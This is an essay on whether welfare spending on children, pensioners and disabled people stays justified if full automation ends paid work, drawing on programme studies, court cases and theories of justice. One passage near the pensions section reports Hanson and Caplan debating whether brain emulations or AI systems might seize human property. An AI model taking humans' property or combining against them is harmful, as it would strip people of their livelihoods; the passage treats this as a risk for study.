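The best evidence that aid to poor families can pay off decades later comes from American programmes of the 1960s to the 1990s. Counties introduced food stamps at different times between 1961 and 1975, so Martha Bailey, Hilary Hoynes and two colleagues could compare children who had access before age five with children who did not, using records covering 17.5 million people. Other economists made similar comparisons with Medicaid, which states introduced and later extended to more children at different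 times.

| Programme and researchers | Gains through work | Other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Food stamps before age five (Bailey and colleagues) | Slightly better education and self-sufficiency | 1.2 more years of life, better neighbourhoods, less prison |
| Medicaid expansions of the 1980s and 1990s (Brown, Kowalski and Lurie) | Higher wages for women, more tax paid | Fewer deaths, more college |
| The introduction of Medicaid (Goodman-Bacon) | More employment, fewer disability benefits | Fewer deaths and less disability |

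Bailey and her colleagues estimated that food stamps for young children produced about $62 in benefits for each dollar of net cost to the government. David Brown, Amanda Kowalski and Ithai Lurie calculated that the federal government had recovered 58 cents of each dollar it spent on expanding Medicaid for children by the time those children were 28. Andrew Goodman-Bacon found that the original Medicaid programme had saved the government more than it cost.

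Full automation would eliminate the benefits in the middle column, but most of those in the right-hand column would remain, and they are substantial. Economists commonly value a year of healthy life at $100,000 or more, and Goodman-Bacon estimates that Medicaid saved more than ten million such years. At those values, the health gains could justify the spending even without any gain in wages.

The food-stamp result should be treated with some caution. An extra 1.2 years of life is a large gain from a few years of help with groceries, and other anti-poverty programmes running in many counties at the time may explain part of it. Poor American children were also worse fed in the 1960s than they are now, so the same help might achieve less today.

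### The child tax credit of 2021

In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit for one year, from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. The old credit grew with a parent's earnings, so the poorest families received little or nothing. Parents with no earnings received the new credit in full, and from July the government paid half of it in monthly instalments. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to a record low of 5.2%.

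Supporters wanted to make the change permanent and defended it as an investment. A group led by Irwin Garfinkel at Columbia University used studies like those of food stamps to estimate that a permanent child allowance would cost about $97 billion a year and bring benefits worth about ten times as much. More than 400 economists signed a letter urging Congress to continue the payments.

Opponents of the expanded child tax credit rarely disputed its benefits for children's futures and focused instead on the parents. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, wanted a work requirement and asked on television whether parents shouldn't make some effort in return. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and two colleagues predicted that 1.5 million parents would leave work if the expansion became permanent, because the credit would no longer reward them for having a job. Most studies of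 the 2021 payments found no measurable fall in employment, but parents knew the payments might soon stop, so those studies could not settle how a permanent credit would affect employment.

Manchin also objected to the cost and was concerned about rising prices. In December he withdrew his support for the bill that contained the extension, and the credit returned to its old form. Child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022. In 2025 Congress raised the maximum credit to $2,200 but still withheld the full amount from the lowest earners.

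Concern about whether adults were working now thus outweighed the investment case. Neither argument would apply under full automation, but supporters could still say that the payments had kept millions of children out of poverty.

### Baby's First Years

In January 2022, weeks after the monthly payments stopped, researchers reported that giving cash to poor mothers had changed the brain activity of their one-year-olds. The finding came from Baby's First Years, a trial that directly tests whether money improves children's development. News coverage connected the finding to the argument over the tax credit.

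In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from 12 maternity wards across four American metropolitan areas. They randomly assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. Mothers could spend the money as they liked. The larger payment equaled 18% of the average mother's income at the start, and the researchers eventually extended the payments to 76 months.

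*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups when the children were four, by which time the first group had received about $16,000 each. The researchers had chosen seven outcomes in advance, including vocabulary, self-control, behaviour, early literacy and brain activity, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of them. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference for six of the outcomes, and for four of those the difference was in the opposite direction. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 points on a test with an average of 100, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

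The early brain result mostly did not persist to age four. In *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and Duncan (2026) found no difference between the payment groups on their main measures at that age. One frequency band was stronger in the higher-payment group, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis, and they want to see it replicated.

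Mothers who received the larger payment did spend more money on books and toys, and more time reading and telling stories to their children. But *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* (2025), by Katherine Magnuson and others on the team, reports no significant reduction in the hardship mothers felt.

The Heritage Foundation's *Universal Basic Income Has Failed Before, but Can It Help Impoverished Children?* wrongly describes the trial as a universal basic income and concludes that such payments are "at best, costly and ineffective". Economic Security Project's *The Case for Cash Remains Strong* (2025) replies that the trial was one of more than 160 American cash pilots in the past decade. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty organisation, argues that $333 may have been too little, especially since the researchers did not adjust it for inflation or family size.

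Noble and colleagues take the last point seriously, as rising prices cut the payment's purchasing power by about 18%. But they also point out that the payment was as large as the tax credits and welfare payments that raised school results in earlier studies. Many of those programmes required parents to work, so the gains might have come partly from the work or from something else that came with the money. The pandemic may also have made the two groups harder to compare, because in 2021 mothers in both were eligible for about $15,000 from the expanded child tax credit and other federal payments.

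Effects could still appear later. The food-stamp studies measured people as adults, and a test at age four might have missed the effects they found. The Baby's First Years analysis plan, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), includes follow-ups at ages six and eight. As of mid-2026, the project's *Publications, by date of publication* listed no results on children's development at age six.

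For now, the trial is good evidence against promising that a modest cash payment will make small children cleverer, but much weaker evidence against making the payment. CLASP mentions parents who could buy a child a new winter coat, and the coat is worth having whatever the child later scores on a vocabulary test. In the worked example, cash with no effect on development has a value of about 1, as it would under full automation. Because some advocates had defended cash by its effects on the brain, it looked like a failure when those effects did not appear.

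### What education is for if it earns nothing

Cash keeps its value without wages, but schools, like the programme in the example, would lose part of their purpose. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that about 80% of the extra pay that graduates earn comes from *signalling*, meaning that a degree shows employers how able and diligent somebody already was. Most economists think the share is lower. Whatever the share, signalling would serve no purpose under full automation, because employers would not be hiring people. Schools also look after children while parents work, and parents without jobs would need this less.

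Other benefits would remain. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in 1997 that education may not make a person more productive, yet she can still gain from reading, arguing, making better-informed choices and having others take her seriously. Philip Oreopoulos and Kjell Salvanes found in 2011 that more educated people are more satisfied with their lives, and that most of the difference remains among people with the same income. This could partly reflect the kind of people who stay at school. Damon Clark and Heather Royer could better separate out the effect of schooling by studying two British laws that raised the school-leaving age, so that children born a few months apart had to stay for different lengths of time. The extra schooling did little for their health. The case for education without wages therefore cannot assume that it improves everything else.

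Governments already educate some children without expecting them to earn. Until 1971 England classed some severely disabled children as unsuitable for education at school and left them to the health authorities. A 1970 act made the education authorities responsible for them, as for other children. The same kind of transfer turned childcare into early education, but few people can have expected this one to produce taxpayers. It covered only tens of thousands of children, in a country with millions of workers to pay for them. It is harder to know whether a state would do as much for every child if none were expected to earn, but oil-rich states, which depend little on their citizens' taxes, also run schools.

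Full automation would also change the programme's cost. In the example, the programme's value fell to 0.4 because it still cost $10,000 after the future wages had gone. But if machines could do all work more cheaply than people, they could also do much of the teaching, cleaning and administration. If this cut the cost to $3,000 and the family still valued the programme at $4,000, its value would be 1.3, and it would again be better than cash.

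## Old-age pensions as a right earned by past work

Pensioners are the largest group that governments support without expecting them to work again. In the United States, Social Security paid benefits to 70 million people in December 2025, most of them retired, and cost $1,609 billion that year, according to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*. Defenders of this spending usually argue that pensioners have earned it, not that it is an investment in their future work. On this view, pensioners have a *contributory right*, a claim to a benefit based on contributions they have already paid.

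A contributory right does not depend on anyone's future work, so full automation would not remove the justification for paying pensions to people who had already contributed. It would, however, stop anyone else from earning the right.

### Roosevelt's payroll tax

Congress created Social Security in 1935 and funded it with a wage tax split between workers and employers. In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, a public administration expert working on a Treasury study, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that the tax had been a mistake. The Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum re* reproduces Gulick's note of the conversation. Roosevelt conceded the economic point but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He said they gave contributors "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, and that with them in place "no damn politician can ever scrap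 my social security program". He added that contributing helped to destroy the "relief attitude".

This is one man's record of a remark Roosevelt made six years after the decision, so it is better evidence of how he explained the tax in 1941 than of why he chose it. But Roosevelt's prediction has held up. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* attributes much of the programme's survival to almost everyone paying in and expecting to collect.

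The 1935 act left out about half the workforce, including farm labourers and domestic servants, and with them most Black workers. Congress did not begin to include these groups until 1950. Before then, they could work all their lives without earning a pension, because workers earned the right to one only through jobs the law covered.

### Flemming v. Nestor

Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes until he retired in 1955. A year later the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It also stopped his pension under a 1954 law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the pension at $55.60 a month. Nestor sued, and a district court agreed that the government had taken an "accrued property right" from him.

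The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1960 by five votes to four, according to Oyez, an archive of the Court's cases. In the Court's *Termination of Benefits Because of Deportation* (1960), Justice John Harlan explained that a pension depends on a worker's record of earnings, not on how much tax he has paid, so a contributor is unlike someone who buys a private annuity. Harlan also noted that Congress had reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the act, and argued that Congress needed this freedom because nobody could predict economic conditions far ahead. The Constitution would protect contributors only against a change that was "patently arbitrary".

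The legal right that Roosevelt described was thus fairly weak. A pensioner can sue for what the current law promises, but Congress can change the law. Politically, the right has been much stronger. When Congress raised the pension age from 65 to 67 in 1983, it did so only for people who were then 45 or younger, although it also began to tax the benefits of better-off pensioners.

Harlan accepted that benefits are "earned" in one sense. He wrote that people who were "functioning members of the economy" in their productive years may justly call on it for protection later. Someone who reached adulthood after full automation could not make even this claim.

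### How workers pay for pensions

Most public pension systems are largely *pay-as-you-go*, which means that this year's workers pay for this year's pensions. The average pension the system can afford is

pension = tax rate × average wage × workers per pensioner

The table applies the formula with a tax rate of 20%.

| Average wage | Workers per pensioner | Tax from each worker | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
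| 40,000 | 3 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The second row shows an ageing population, and the third shows what happens if machines push wages down. The government would need a tax rate of 80%, or 18,000 per pensioner from other taxes, to keep paying a pension of 24,000 with wages at 10,000. The pension is 60% of the average wage in both the first and third rows, so pensioners keep pace with workers, but neither group gets any share of what the machines produce.

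In the United States, the Social Security tax is 12.4% on wages up to $184,500, and about 2.6 workers pay in for each beneficiary. In 2025 the programme spent $160 billion more than it received. A trust fund built up from past surpluses covered the gap, but at the start of 2026 it held only about 18 months' spending. The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) reports that the trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032. They estimate that incoming revenue would then cover 78% of retirement benefits. If Congress merged the fund with the healthier one for disabled workers, the combined fund would last until 2034.

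The outlook worsened mainly for demographic reasons. The trustees now assume 1.75 children per woman, down from 1.90 a year earlier. They also raised their forecasts of productivity and earnings, which improved the programme's finances. Faster productivity growth helps Social Security as long as wages rise with it, and under full automation they might not.

Employees' share of national income has already fallen, to 51.9% in 2024 from the mid-to-high 50s in the postwar decades, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned that payroll-tax revenue could collapse and wants to tax capital more heavily instead. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, replies that such a collapse would require labour's share to fall dramatically for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because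 displaced workers will find other jobs. That is a reason to doubt that full automation is coming, but it does not make the pension system any safer if it does.

### New Zealand's flat pension

New Zealand pays the same basic pension to nearly every long-term resident over 65, out of general taxes. The Ministry of Social Development's *Description of New Zealand’s Current Retirement Income Policies* (2025) explains that the pension does not depend on past earnings or contributions, or on the pensioner's income or wealth. About 930,000 people received it in March 2025. A person living alone got NZ$1,077 a fortnight after tax.

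The country had briefly tried something closer to Roosevelt's design. In 1974 a Labour government introduced compulsory contributions of 8% of pay, and each worker's pension depended on what they had paid in. The opposition leader, Robert Muldoon, promised to replace the scheme with a flat pension from the age of 60 for anyone who had lived in the country for ten years. The Press' *Election Vital to Muldoon Plan* (1975) described this as "a universal basic income". Muldoon's party ran television advertisements with dancing Cossacks to suggest that Labour's scheme would lead to communism. It won the 1975 election by 55 seats to 32, and Muldoon ended the scheme 16 days after the vote, according to the NZ Herald. The Retirement Commission's *A Snapshot of Aotearoa New Zealand's Retirement Income History* records that voters rejected another compulsory savings plan in 1997, with 91.8% against.

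Contributions did not save Labour's scheme from a politician who wanted to scrap it, but the scheme was less than a year old and hardly anyone had a pension to lose. The flat pension has lasted for half a century without contributions, which is stronger evidence against Roosevelt's argument. New Zealand has trimmed it, for example by raising the eligibility age to 65, but the United States has also raised its pension age.

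The idea that people earn a pension through past work still has some influence on the flat pension. In 2021 Parliament began to raise the residence requirement from 10 years to 20, partly out of fairness to long-term residents who, in the Ministry's words, "have sustained, and continue to sustain" the country and its economy.

In *Escaping Muldoon's Shadow*, Coleman (2025) argues that New Zealand's pension system costs young people too much. He also thinks that its taxes discourage work more than contributions would, because contributors expect to get some of their money back as a pension. The second objection would not apply under full automation, because there would be no work to discourage. New Zealand would also find it easier to fund pensions than countries that rely on contributions, since its pension already draws on taxes on profits and spending.

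Its rules would still cause trouble, because the law requires the pension for a married couple to lie between 66% and 72.5% of the average wage after tax. If wages fell by three-quarters, the upper limit would too, however rich the country had become, and Parliament would have to change the law to pay more.

### Who would still have a work record

Suppose everyone in the United States had started work at 22 and full automation ended all jobs in 2040. A retired worker's pension requires about ten years of work. The formula averages a person's best 35 years of earnings and counts missing years as zero.

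| Year of birth | Age in 2040 | Years worked | Earned pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 65 | 43 | Full |
| 2000 | 40 | 18 | Reduced, based on about half her usual wage |
| 2010 | 30 | 8 | None |
| 2020 | 20 | 0 | None |

A woman born in 2000 could retire in 2067 and draw her pension into the 2090s, half a century after the last job disappeared. A neighbour ten years younger would get no pension, despite having paid the pension tax for eight years.

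Even the older woman's claim might be worth little. Before averaging her earnings, the formula adjusts them for the change in average wages up to the year she turns 60, which normally raises them. But if the average wage in that year were a quarter of what it was when she earned $60,000, the formula would count that salary as $15,000. Congress could easily correct this, but she would depend on its goodwill, because under *Flemming v. Nestor* she has no property right to a better formula.

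Governments already give people pension rights for years in which they earned nothing. In Germany, a parent gets three years of pension credit for each child born since 1992. A law passed in December 2025 raises the credit for children born earlier from two and a half years to three (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Stabilisierung des Rentenniveaus und zur vollständigen Gleichstellung der Kindererziehungszeiten*, 2025). The change applies from January 2027, but payments will start in 2028, with arrears, according to Familienportal NRW's *Mothers' pension III comes into force in 2027*. These years count as contribution years and can be enough on their own to qualify for a pension, as the German benefits guide betanet explains. The minimum is five years, so a parent of two who has never had a job can get a small pension. Taxpayers cover the cost of the latest extension, according to the bill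 published by the Bundestag (2025).

Other countries have rules like Germany's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts nine members that give parents credits or bonuses even if they never took a career break. On average, its members' mandatory pensions make up about half of the pension a mother of two would otherwise lose by spending five years out of work.

Credits like these show that legislators can decide what counts as a contribution, but the usual reasons for them depend on work. They compensate parents for lost wages and reward people for raising the next generation of contributors. Under full automation, parents would lose no wages and their children would pay no contributions, so the credits would have to be justified by the value of raising a child itself. They would also leave out people without children. A government could add credits for looking after relatives,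 studying or volunteering, but once nearly everyone qualified, the result would be close to New Zealand's flat pension and would take more paperwork to run.

### Humanity in retirement

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, see pensioners as a reason for optimism. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that countries have spent more on elderly people, disabled people and parents of young children as they have grown richer. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35% over about a century. They calculate that if full automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult more than $150,000 a year. Revenue might not keep pace with output, however, because the payroll tax that funds Social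 Security applies to wages and would raise nothing from a tenfold rise in profits.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, compares humanity to retirees. He imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains that typically think roughly a thousand times faster than people. Humans could not compete with ems for jobs and would live on investments. Hanson writes that "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff", and thinks it reasonable to hope that ems would leave humans in peace too.

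In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy protected them. He believes there are also economic reasons to respect property rights. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to, where it matters most that the inhabitants obey the law. The AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents a related proposal to give AI systems property rights, so that stealing from humans would undermine a system the AIs also relied on.

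The economist Bryan Caplan, in an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), objected that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be around 40%, which implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee. A reader of his blog objected that robots could easily recognise humans as a separate group and combine against them. Workers who robbed pensioners today, by contrast, would be robbing their own parents.

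The comparison also applies to fewer people than it seems to, because Hanson's retirees own assets. He accepts that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. Many American pensioners have little besides Social Security, which the Supreme Court has said is not their property. They depend on other people's willingness to keep paying, and the reasons for that willingness may not extend to people who are not pensioners.

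Old people without a work record in the United States can get help through Supplemental Security Income, a federal minimum income that Congress passed in 1972. In 2026 it paid a single person at most $994 a month, about three-quarters of the poverty line, while the average retired worker on Social Security received about $2,070. Part of the difference is deliberate, since Social Security is meant to replace some of a worker's wages, but the gap also suggests that people with no earned claim should expect less.

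The political importance of the earned claim is disputed. Wilbur Cohen, who helped design Social Security, argued that it was safe because it appealed to the middle class, and that without such appeal "programs don't get appropriations". The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, counters that generous aid to the elderly poor had enthusiastic support at every stage of the programme's history. If so, many pensioners would keep public support even without a work record, though younger adults might not get the same sympathy.

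Pensioners also vote in large numbers, which protects their pensions. Under full automation, people without jobs would be nearly the whole electorate, so they would have the same protection as long as elections still decided how the state spent its money.

The expectation of growing old is harder to replace. A worker of 30 who pays for other people's pensions is supporting a system she will need herself, but an owner of data centres has little reason to expect ever to live on the basic payment. Hanson's ems would share the pensioners' position, because their minds would become less flexible after a century or two of experience, and they would retire and run at slower speeds. He therefore expects retired ems to be humanity's allies in keeping the ems' society stable. But AI systems that are not copies of human brains might never retire.

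## Disabled people and claims that do not rest on work

Unlike pensioners, who have worked, and children, who may work later, some disabled people have never had a job and never will. Rich countries support them anyway, because people who can't earn a living need some other way to live. Tudor England supported the "impotent" poor for much the same reason. Full automation would leave almost everybody without property unable to earn a living, so the treatment of disabled people is the nearest thing to a precedent.

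### How the law tests for inability to work

The United States applies a strict test to adults who claim disability benefits. A claimant must have a medical condition that will last at least a year or end in death, and that prevents her from doing her previous work or any other substantial work "which exists in the national economy". It makes no difference whether there is a vacancy near her home or whether anyone would hire her.

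Pauline Thomas operated a lift until her employer abolished the job in 1995. She had heart disease and back and neck trouble, and applied for benefits the following year. Officials decided she was still well enough to operate a lift. Thomas replied that hardly any lifts needed an operator any more. In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against her, holding that officials need not ask whether a claimant's old job still exists if she is fit to do it.

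This test would give strange results under full automation. Officials consider only the past jobs that a claimant held in the last five years, so a few years after the last job disappeared, a woman with a bad back might well qualify, because there would be no work in the economy that she could do. Her healthy neighbour would be just as unable to earn a living but would not qualify, because the law requires a medical cause.

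Britain has separate benefits for lost earnings and for the extra costs of disability. Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, includes a health element for people assessed as having limited capability for work. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with extra costs, and people can claim it whether or not they have a job, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026). If nobody could earn, limited capability for work would no longer distinguish those who receive the health element from anyone else. Disabled people would still face extra costs that others do not, though cheaper goods and robot carers might reduce them.

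### The Americans with Disabilities Act as a way to save money

Even disabled people's claims have often come with a promise of future work. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled people and requires employers to make "reasonable accommodations" for them, such as adapted equipment or different hours. Most people think of it as a civil rights law, but Bagenstos shows in *The Americans with Disabilities Act as welfare reform* that President George H. W. Bush, the law's sponsors and many disabled campaigners also presented it as a way to move people off benefits and save the country money.

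The record supports him. Congress stated in the Act's opening findings that discrimination cost the country "billions of dollars in unnecessary expenses resulting from dependency and nonproductivity". When Bush signed the Act, he told employers that the country spent almost $200 billion a year supporting disabled Americans, "in effect, to keep them dependent".

There was already reason to doubt how much the Act could save. According to ADA Chronicles, a study of disability spending by Monroe Berkowitz of Rutgers University found that only about a third of disabled people of working age had jobs, and that only a third of those without jobs received federal benefits. Finding work for the rest might bring in some tax, but it would not take anyone off federal benefits.

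In theory, the Americans with Disabilities Act could either raise or lower employment among disabled people. The ban on discrimination should lead firms to hire more of them, while the cost of accommodations and the risk of lawsuits should make firms more reluctant. Acemoglu and Angrist (2001), in *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, found that after the Act took effect, employment fell sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40. *Consequences of the Americans With Disabilities Act* (1998), NBER's summary of their working paper, calls this a clear break from past trends.

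The pattern of the fall suggests that the Act was partly responsible. The effect was larger in states with more discrimination complaints, and it appeared larger in medium-sized firms, possibly because the smallest firms were exempt. Firms hired fewer disabled people, but disabled workers did not leave or lose their jobs any less often. Fear of being sued for dismissing someone should have reduced dismissals as well as hiring, so Acemoglu and Angrist doubted that it was the whole explanation.

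Later researchers disagreed about the size of the effect and whether it lasted. Jolls and Prescott (2005) compared states according to the disability laws they already had before 1990. They attributed the early fall in employment to the requirement to provide accommodations, but thought other causes might explain the later decline. Douglas Kruse and Lisa Schur found that employment had fallen or risen depending on how they defined disability. *Boosting Employment for People with Disabilities*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, concludes that after more than 30 years there is little evidence that the Act had much impact on employment.

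So the Act may have done less harm than the early studies suggested, but nobody has shown that it produced the promised savings. The number of disabled workers on Social Security rose from about 3 million in 1990 to 5 million in 2000 and nearly 9 million in 2014. The economists David Autor and Mark Duggan attributed much of the growth up to the early 2000s to looser rules that Congress passed in 1984 and to weak demand for less-educated workers, whose falling wages made the benefit more attractive.

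The economic promise also affected how judges read the law. In the Act's first decade, disabled people who sued under it lost more often than any other group of litigants in the federal courts except prisoners. Many campaigners thought judges had misunderstood the Act, but Bagenstos argues that many of the rulings make sense if its purpose was to reduce the cost of dependency. On that view, the law should protect people who could hardly work without it, and require only the adjustments that get them into jobs at a reasonable cost. He dislikes most of these rulings, but his explanation suggests that presenting a right as an investment can narrow it as well as win votes for it.

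The Act kept its support even though it did not deliver the savings. In 2008 Congress overturned several of the restrictive rulings and widened the definition of disability, with large majorities of both parties in favour. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that a programme depends on the economic case politicians made for it, because an anti-discrimination law costs the Treasury much less than a benefit does.

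### Britain's dispute over disability benefits

In March 2025 Keir Starmer's government proposed cuts to PIP and to the health element of Universal Credit. According to official figures given by Murphy and Thwaites (2025) in *No workaround*, the package would save £4.8 billion in 2029–30, leave 3.2 million families worse off and push 250,000 people into poverty. The government also promised £1.9 billion over four years to help people find work, more than half of it in the last year.

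Ministers defended the cuts as a way to raise employment. The UK government's *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms* (2025) states that the existing system discouraged work and that, in the government's "judgement", the reforms would increase employment. The document does not estimate the increase or include it in the poverty figures.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) did not include a gain either. The OBR's *The potential impacts of welfare reforms that have not been incorporated* explains that the government had supplied no robust analysis and that there was too little time to produce one. It adds that cuts to PIP give people little extra reason to work, because people with jobs can receive PIP too. The OBR counted the effect on jobs of only one welfare measure, the reversal of an earlier plan to tighten assessments, which it expected to reduce employment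 by 16,000.

Critics of the cuts also argued about jobs. The Resolution Foundation's *Health and disability benefit reforms could boost employment* estimated that the new support could add up to 48,000 jobs in 2029–30, and urged ministers to provide it sooner. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Health-related benefit cuts will deliver higher poverty, not employment* gave 105,000 extra people in work, about 3% of those affected, as a reasonable upper limit for the reforms. These figures undermine the claim that the cuts were mainly a way to help people into work, but arguing on these terms has the drawback of implying that the cuts would have been right if more people had found jobs.

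In July 2025 a rebellion by Labour MPs forced the government to drop its changes to PIP, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The government kept its cut to the health element, which is for people who cannot work. From April 2026 that payment fell by half, to £50 a week, for most new claimants. The two benefits may have been treated differently less because of their purposes than because the PIP changes would have taken money from existing claimants.

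Stephen Timms, the minister for disability, then led a review of PIP with disabled people. The UK government told the review to stay within the OBR's spending forecast but not to look for savings. According to the Resolution Foundation's *PIP isn't working, so what would*, the inflation-adjusted cost of working-age disability benefits rose from £14 billion in 2019–20 to £28 billion in 2026–27 and is forecast to reach £34 billion by 2030–31.

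Scope, a disability charity, asked the Timms Review in *New report finds that Personal Independence Payment is not working* to keep PIP tied to extra costs and ignore whether a claimant could work. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, wanted the benefit to depend on need and never to carry work conditions. The review largely agreed in its final report. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026), its proposals include keeping a cash payment and assessing people's real costs and the barriers they face. The review also said the reformed benefit should help disabled people take part in society, through jobs but also through family life, education and volunteering. Its interim report had called participation "more than an economic question".

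This proposal would need the least rewriting of all the British proposals under full automation, but it is uncertain whether ministers will pay for it. McRae (2026), in *How disability benefit cuts for under-25s could cost the government*, describes how the threat of cuts had returned a week earlier with Alan Milburn's report on young people. Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that ministers were working on changes to PIP that would cause many people aged 25 and over to lose the benefit altogether.

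McFadden told Parliament that the welfare state should be judged by "the story of people's lives" as well as by their monthly incomes. On income, it is failing many disabled people. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation reports that more than three-fifths of destitute people have a disability or a limiting condition. Hardly anyone in Britain denies that people who cannot work deserve support, yet many of them are destitute.

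In *Welfare for the 21st century*, the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy objected that the debate was mostly about budgets and jobs. He cited two randomised trials that he had helped to run. In an Austrian town, every long-term unemployed person offered a guaranteed job took it, and in Germany people who received €1,200 a month for three years worked as much as a comparison group. Neither trial was about disabled people, so they provide little evidence about PIP. He also argued more generally that how much a society cares about people who are disabled or out of work is a moral choice, and that no "objective reason" requires it to care little.

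### Justice as a bargain

Some philosophers have tried to find such a reason. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that morality consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because each gains from cooperating. Each person brings to the bargain what she could have on her own, as long as she did not get it by making others worse off. The parties then divide only the surplus that cooperation creates.

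Gauthier's rule for the division measures how much each person gives up:

concession = (largest possible claim − actual share) ÷ (largest possible claim − what she has alone)

The fair bargain minimizes the largest share of a possible gain that anyone has to give up. Suppose one worker can produce 10 alone, another can produce 20, and together they can produce 60. The first could claim at most 40, since the second would not accept less than 20. If the first gets 25, he gives up 15 of the 30 he could have gained, or half. The second could claim at most 50, gets 35, and also gives up half. When two people can divide a surplus as they like, the fair bargain always splits it equally.

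| Who bargains | Alone | Together | Surplus | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers | 10 and 20 | 60 | 30 | 25 and 35 |
| A worker and a person who cannot work | 20 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 and 0 |
| An owner of machines and a healthy adult | 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 and 0 |

Under Gauthier's theory, a person who cannot work gets nothing, because there is no surplus to share. He accepted this result, writing that people with severe disabilities from birth, along with animals and the unborn, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He treated pensioners differently because they had earned their benefits through earlier work.

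Under full automation a healthy adult is outside the bargain too, like the disabled person. If she can still add a little, as in Restrepo's model, she gets half of what she adds. Within the theory, she could improve her position in two ways. She and others like her could cooperate among themselves, if they had land and tools. If she lost her job to machines, she might also argue that the machines' owners got rich by making her worse off, which Gauthier forbids, though he did not regard ordinary market competition as a wrong of this kind. A person who has never been able to work could not make that argument.

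The political philosopher John Rawls avoided Gauthier's conclusion. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or place in it. He argued that they would want the worst-off to do as well as possible, because they might turn out to be poor themselves. But he assumed that every citizen is a "fully cooperating" member of society over a complete life, and that nobody has unusual medical needs. He wanted to solve the central case first and leave severe disability for later, and he never said much about it.

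Rawls postponed the question of what justice requires for people who cannot take part in social cooperation. Full automation would put most people in that position, at least if cooperating means producing things. His defenders can reply that citizens also cooperate by obeying fair rules and by giving one another reasons for their political demands, which people without jobs could still do. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities could not, so the reply would cover the healthy unemployed but leave Rawls's original question unanswered.

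### Nussbaum, Kittay and Buchanan

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that theories of this kind confuse the question of who designs the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. Even if only some people can take part in the design, that doesn't mean the principles should serve only them. She started from what a life of human dignity requires, such as health, play, friendship and some control over one's surroundings, and held that every person has a claim to a minimum level of each. This claim does not depend on what the person produces, so automation would not affect it.

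Her theory is less definite about who must pay and what happens above the minimum. The owners of the machines could provide decent health care and housing for all and keep everything else without breaking her rules, unless the resulting inequality left people without political control.

Eva Feder Kittay wrote about the question as a philosopher and as the mother of Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. *Love's Labor* (1999) starts from the fact that everyone has been completely dependent on somebody, and most people will be again. Caregivers lose time and income, and become dependent in turn. Kittay's model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. In Kittay's view, receiving care creates an obligation. People can rarely return the care to the person who gave it, so they meet the obligation by helping to support others who need care and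 those who care for them.

This is still a form of reciprocity, but it does not require the baby or the disabled adult to give anything back. If machines did most of the caring, carers would need less compensation, which would weaken half of Kittay's argument. The other half would remain, because the owners of the machines were also once babies who needed care.

Allen Buchanan attacked the idea of contribution more directly. In a 1990 article he contrasted justice as reciprocity, which gives rights only to people who can contribute, with "subject-centred" justice, which bases rights on features of the person, such as her needs. He pointed out that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how her society organises work. Someone who can't read has little trouble in a farming village but a great deal in an economy of offices. Buchanan later compared choosing an economy to a family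 choosing a card game. If the adults pick bridge, the small children can't play, partly because of their age and partly because of the game chosen.

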